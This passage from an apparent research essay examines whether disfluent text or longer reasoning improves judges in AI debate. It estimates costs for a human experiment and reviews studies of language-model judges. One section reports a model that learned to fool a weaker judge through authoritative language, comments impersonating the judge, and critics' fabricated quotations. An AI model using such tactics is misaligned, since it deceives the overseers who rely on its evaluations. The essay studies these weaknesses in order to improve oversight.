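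In half of the debates, the honest side should make the longer argument. For each question, the honest side should speak first as often as it speaks second. The obvious answer should be right in some debates and wrong in others, so that judges who merely distrust their first impressions don't appear to have improved.

The researchers could ask half the judges for a quick verdict as soon as they finish reading, then a final one, to see which judges changed a wrong answer to a right one and which did the reverse. The other half would give only a final verdict, so the researchers could check whether giving an early verdict affects the final one.

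The results should include everyone who starts. Liu and colleagues excluded 29 of 400 participants for reading faster than 400 words a minute, which is sensible when all the judges have the same display. In this experiment, the same rule would remove more people from the clear version than from the roughened one, because hard-to-read print slows reading, and the groups would no longer be comparable. The researchers should also report how many people gave up on each version, and give separate results for readers with poor sight or dyslexia.

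The experiment would need to be much larger than earlier ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in judges' accuracy from 75 to 80 percent, with the usual two-sided 5 percent test, researchers need about 1,090 independent judgments for each version of the transcript. Detecting an increase from 75 to 77 percent requires about 7,150 for each. Liu and colleagues had only enough judges in total to fill a third of one group of 1,090.

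These numbers apply to a single comparison in which each judgment comes from a different person. Comparing four versions with the clear one, and tightening the significance threshold accordingly, raises 1,090 to about 1,550. Having each person judge ten debates would make recruitment easier and reveal any effect of fatigue, but one person's judgments tend to be similar, and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them would raise the original 1,090 to about 1,580. The debates should also cover many questions, because a result from four detective stories might depend on those stories.

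At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid for one debate, an experiment with five groups of 1,090 people would cost about $25,000 before bonuses and fees. If a version made no difference, the 95 percent interval would extend about 3.6 points either way, which would rule out a large benefit but not a small one. With 7,150 people per group, the interval would extend 1.4 points either way, and the experiment would cost about $160,000. Detecting a gain of 0.8 points, the most that the CRT data suggest for hard-to-read print, would take about 45,000 judgments per group. If money ran short, the roughened version would be the first to drop.

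## When the judge is a language model

People can't read every debate that AI systems might produce, so in many experiments the judge is another language model, usually a weaker one than the debaters. Changing the font doesn't affect such a judge. Before the model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The same words produce the same numbers whether they are set in black 12-point type or faint grey italics.

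An experimenter can still degrade the text in other ways. Misspellings, scrambled letters and odd formatting change the tokens, but a misspelling also changes the words themselves and can destroy information that faint print would preserve. Some models also accept images, and only an image of the page reproduces the typeface and contrast that the Princeton students saw.

### Misspelled text

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested models on four sets of questions covering reading comprehension, common sense, passage continuation and mathematics. In one word in ten, they either replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent characters.

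| Model | Clean text | Keyboard errors | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, thinking off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

"Thinking" here means writing out reasoning before answering. It made no difference to GPT-5.4 on clean text, but with keyboard errors the model lost 15 points with thinking on and only 9 with it off. Thinking didn't reduce the effect of noise in this case, although *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that more reasoning steps make a model more tolerant of noise. The paper also argues that even endless reasoning can't remove the effect of noise.

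Adding fillers such as "um" did almost no harm, so longer text was not the problem. According to Zhu and colleagues, a misspelled word breaks into unusual fragments, which draw too much of the model's attention. The size of the damage is less certain, because with swapped characters Llama-3.1-8B lost 28 points on the mathematics problems in the main experiment but only 1 point in a separate comparison with 500 problems and the same rate of errors.

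Some of the damage is lost information. Numbers accounted for most of the failures on the mathematics problems. A reader can work out that "expkains" means "explains", but a typo that turns 15 into 16 creates a different problem, and careful thought won't recover the original. Other damage is avoidable. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B, with thinking off, solved about 44 percent of mathematics problems containing character noise. An added instruction raised this to 68 percent and a worked example to 79 percent, so many of the noisy problems must still have contained enough information to solve them.

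Noticing typos doesn't seem to be enough to keep a model accurate. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), models remarked on typos in legal questions, yet their accuracy generally fell as the typos became more frequent.

Even harmless rewording can change a model judge's verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares how often 25 model judges agreed with themselves when a request was repeated exactly and when it was reworded. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. A roughened transcript would therefore probably change some verdicts, but it would not necessarily improve them.

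### Hard-to-read images

The closest match to the 2007 experiments is *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which compares questions given as text with the same questions shown as images. One strong model was 3.1 percentage points less accurate with images overall. The gap grew to 7.7 points for small 9-point type and 9.2 for brush-style handwriting, and almost disappeared for large or standard type. The model was slightly more accurate with some clear fonts than with text, but hard-to-read fonts only lowered its accuracy.

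Misreading doesn't fully explain such losses. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), models did worse on images of problems even though they could copy out the words and solve the problems from the copy. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of seven models, found that they were much less likely to reason step by step when a question came as an image. They also made more calculation mistakes on images, but not more conceptual mistakes.

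If difficulty prompted analysis, models should have reasoned more about the images. But the study compared images with text, not clear images with unclear ones, so the change of format may explain the result. When the researchers trained a model on its own reasoning about the text versions, its accuracy on images rose to match or exceed its accuracy on text.

### Whether noise ever helps

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) comes closest to showing a disfluency effect in model judges. The judges saw an answer together with the reasoning behind it. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning with factual statements, nearly all the judges accepted fewer answers. The researchers suggest that smooth reasoning had been misleading judges into accepting wrong answers, but the judges may only have become more doubtful of every answer.

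In another possible case, from physics, *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026) reports that a little noise sometimes moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from a completely wrong answer to a less wrong one on a question about spectral data. The researchers speculate that noise can nudge a model away from a bad shortcut, much as Alter and colleagues hoped faint print would do for people. But this is an anecdote about one question, and ordinary variation between answers could explain it. Noise lowered scores across the benchmark as a whole.

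Earlier research also suggested that models answer better when irrelevant documents surround the useful one. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) traces much of that benefit to the instructions, which told models to return a special code when unsure. Llama 2 often returned the code when it should have answered. With better instructions, the benefit mostly disappeared, although Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 points under one of them.

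Noise may be more useful in training. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding noise and irrelevant content to training examples improved models' reasoning, but also made it shorter. A judge reading a transcript that was made harder to read is also in a different situation, because it is not being trained on that transcript.

None of these experiments shows that hard-to-read text makes a model reason for longer and give better answers as a result. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that models gave more attention to the form of words as the letters became more scrambled. That is closer to a person working to make out small print than to a person checking their answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

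### Problems with a tempting answer

Language models used to fall for CRT-style problems. Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that the weakest model gave the lure on 80 percent of questions and solved 5 percent, while the strongest solved 96 percent. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) compares these results with a test of Jev, a decision model that chooses from a list of options. Jev picked the right answer 99 percent of the time on 150 such questions. Its task was easier because the correct answer was on the list, so Jev only had to check it. A debate judge has the same advantage if one debater is right.

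Some current models can still give lures when asked to imitate people. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave models human profiles and had them take two versions of the CRT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a lure, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave one in 2,400 responses. On one version, 25.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's answers were lures, compared with 41.1 percent of people's. Turning thinking off removed most of the model's lures. It was probably using its reasoning to work out what the person would say, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it solves the problems for itself.

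High scores on the standard problems may also reflect memory. The bat-and-ball problem is so well known that a model could learn "5 cents" without learning to check anything. If the question is changed to say that the bat costs $1.00, instead of $1.00 more than the ball, the correct answer is 10 cents, but a model relying on memory may still answer 5 cents.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) altered riddles in this way so that a literal answer was correct. It tested nine models, and those that had memorised a riddle did better on the original and worse on the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to literal reasoning for the altered riddles, but each of the other models still looked for a clever answer in more than a third of them.

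Writing out its reasoning helps a language model less when the correct answer is surprising. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), when models predicted the effects of policies, reasoning multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general but by only about 5 when the correct answer was counterintuitive. Models did no better on familiar studies. They were right only 39 percent of the time about a well-known experiment that fined parents for collecting their children late from daycare.

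### More reasoning before the verdict

A countdown would not make a model reason more, because the model does no work while it waits. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) instead treats the amount of reasoning a model does before answering as the counterpart of a forced delay for people. Many models have a setting that controls that amount.

More reasoning helps some judges. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found significant gains in accuracy, especially in subjects that require a lot of reasoning, but larger models had less room to improve. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which used an easier test, judges averaged 96.5 percent, and lowering the reasoning effort did not change their accuracy or leniency.

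Whether written reasoning helps also depends on the form of the verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges that scored each answer did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. The researchers think that committing to one line of reasoning made the judges' scores reflect less of their uncertainty. Reasoning mostly helped when judges had to choose between two answers, as a debate judge does.

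Judges that think first also seem less easily biased. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), thinking raised the consistency of verdicts from about 74 to 83 percent in a test of whether judges favour longer answers, with smaller gains for other biases. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and thinking doesn't remove every weakness. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), adding fake citations changed about 30 percent of verdicts for every judge that wrote out its answers, including Claude Opus with thinking on. Software that checks quotations, as in Michael and colleagues' debates, might protect against fake citations better than longer reasoning would.

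#### When longer reasoning fails

Forcing a model to think for a minimum length is the closest equivalent to locking a person's answer button. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tried this on three sets of mathematics problems. Raising the minimum did not steadily improve accuracy, and too much reasoning lowered it. Having the model work through a problem several times independently was more reliable than making it continue one line of thought.

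A model's reasoning sometimes only defends an answer the model has already reached, as people may do when they spend extra time on a problem. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers predicted a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to justify that answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning seldom changes an answer when the model's initial belief is strong. Telling a judge to think may therefore help least when the judge starts out confident in a wrong answer.

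Longer thinking can also shift a model's threshold without making it better at telling cases apart. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested how four models decided whether to refuse harmful and harmless requests. Thinking left 70 to 97 percent of the decisions unchanged. Where it changed them, it mostly made a model more or less willing to comply in general, and no model consistently improved on both kinds of request.

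### Debates with model judges

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a hurried judge in a debate. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever the judge, a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), accepted its answer. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided, and earned a reward if the judge rejected it.

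Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by using authoritative language and even inserting comments that impersonated the judge. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step, and its verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The text a judge reads can evidently change how much it reasons, even when its settings stay the same.

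The researchers then turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts became much less reliable, and the critic learned to fabricate quotations, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the first model reply to the critic repaired much of the damage, and the trained model became almost as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and no reply. The experiment changed the reasoning setting and the word limit together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The harm from removing a judge's usual reasoning also doesn't mean that adding more would help.

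*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked at whether judges checked what they read. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and argued for it, with or without a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The gains below are in macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had tested the solution themselves.

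| Debater and judge | Gain from a critic | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Telling judges to check the objection is therefore worth trying, but it might not have helped those pairs. Their critics were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions, so the judges had little to gain from them. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. The first gain also depended partly on the instructions, falling to 7.3 points with a simpler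 prompt.

Reading a debate can strengthen a model's first opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20 percent. Because the false beliefs came from the instructions, a model that kept to them may have been obeying rather than reasoning badly.

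Making judges discuss the case afterwards added more reasoning, with mixed results. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of seven drawn from different models, which didn't have to agree, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent. Judges in the minority often switched to the majority's verdict, and in panels of identical models, those who started with the correct answer switched more often than those who started with the wrong one.
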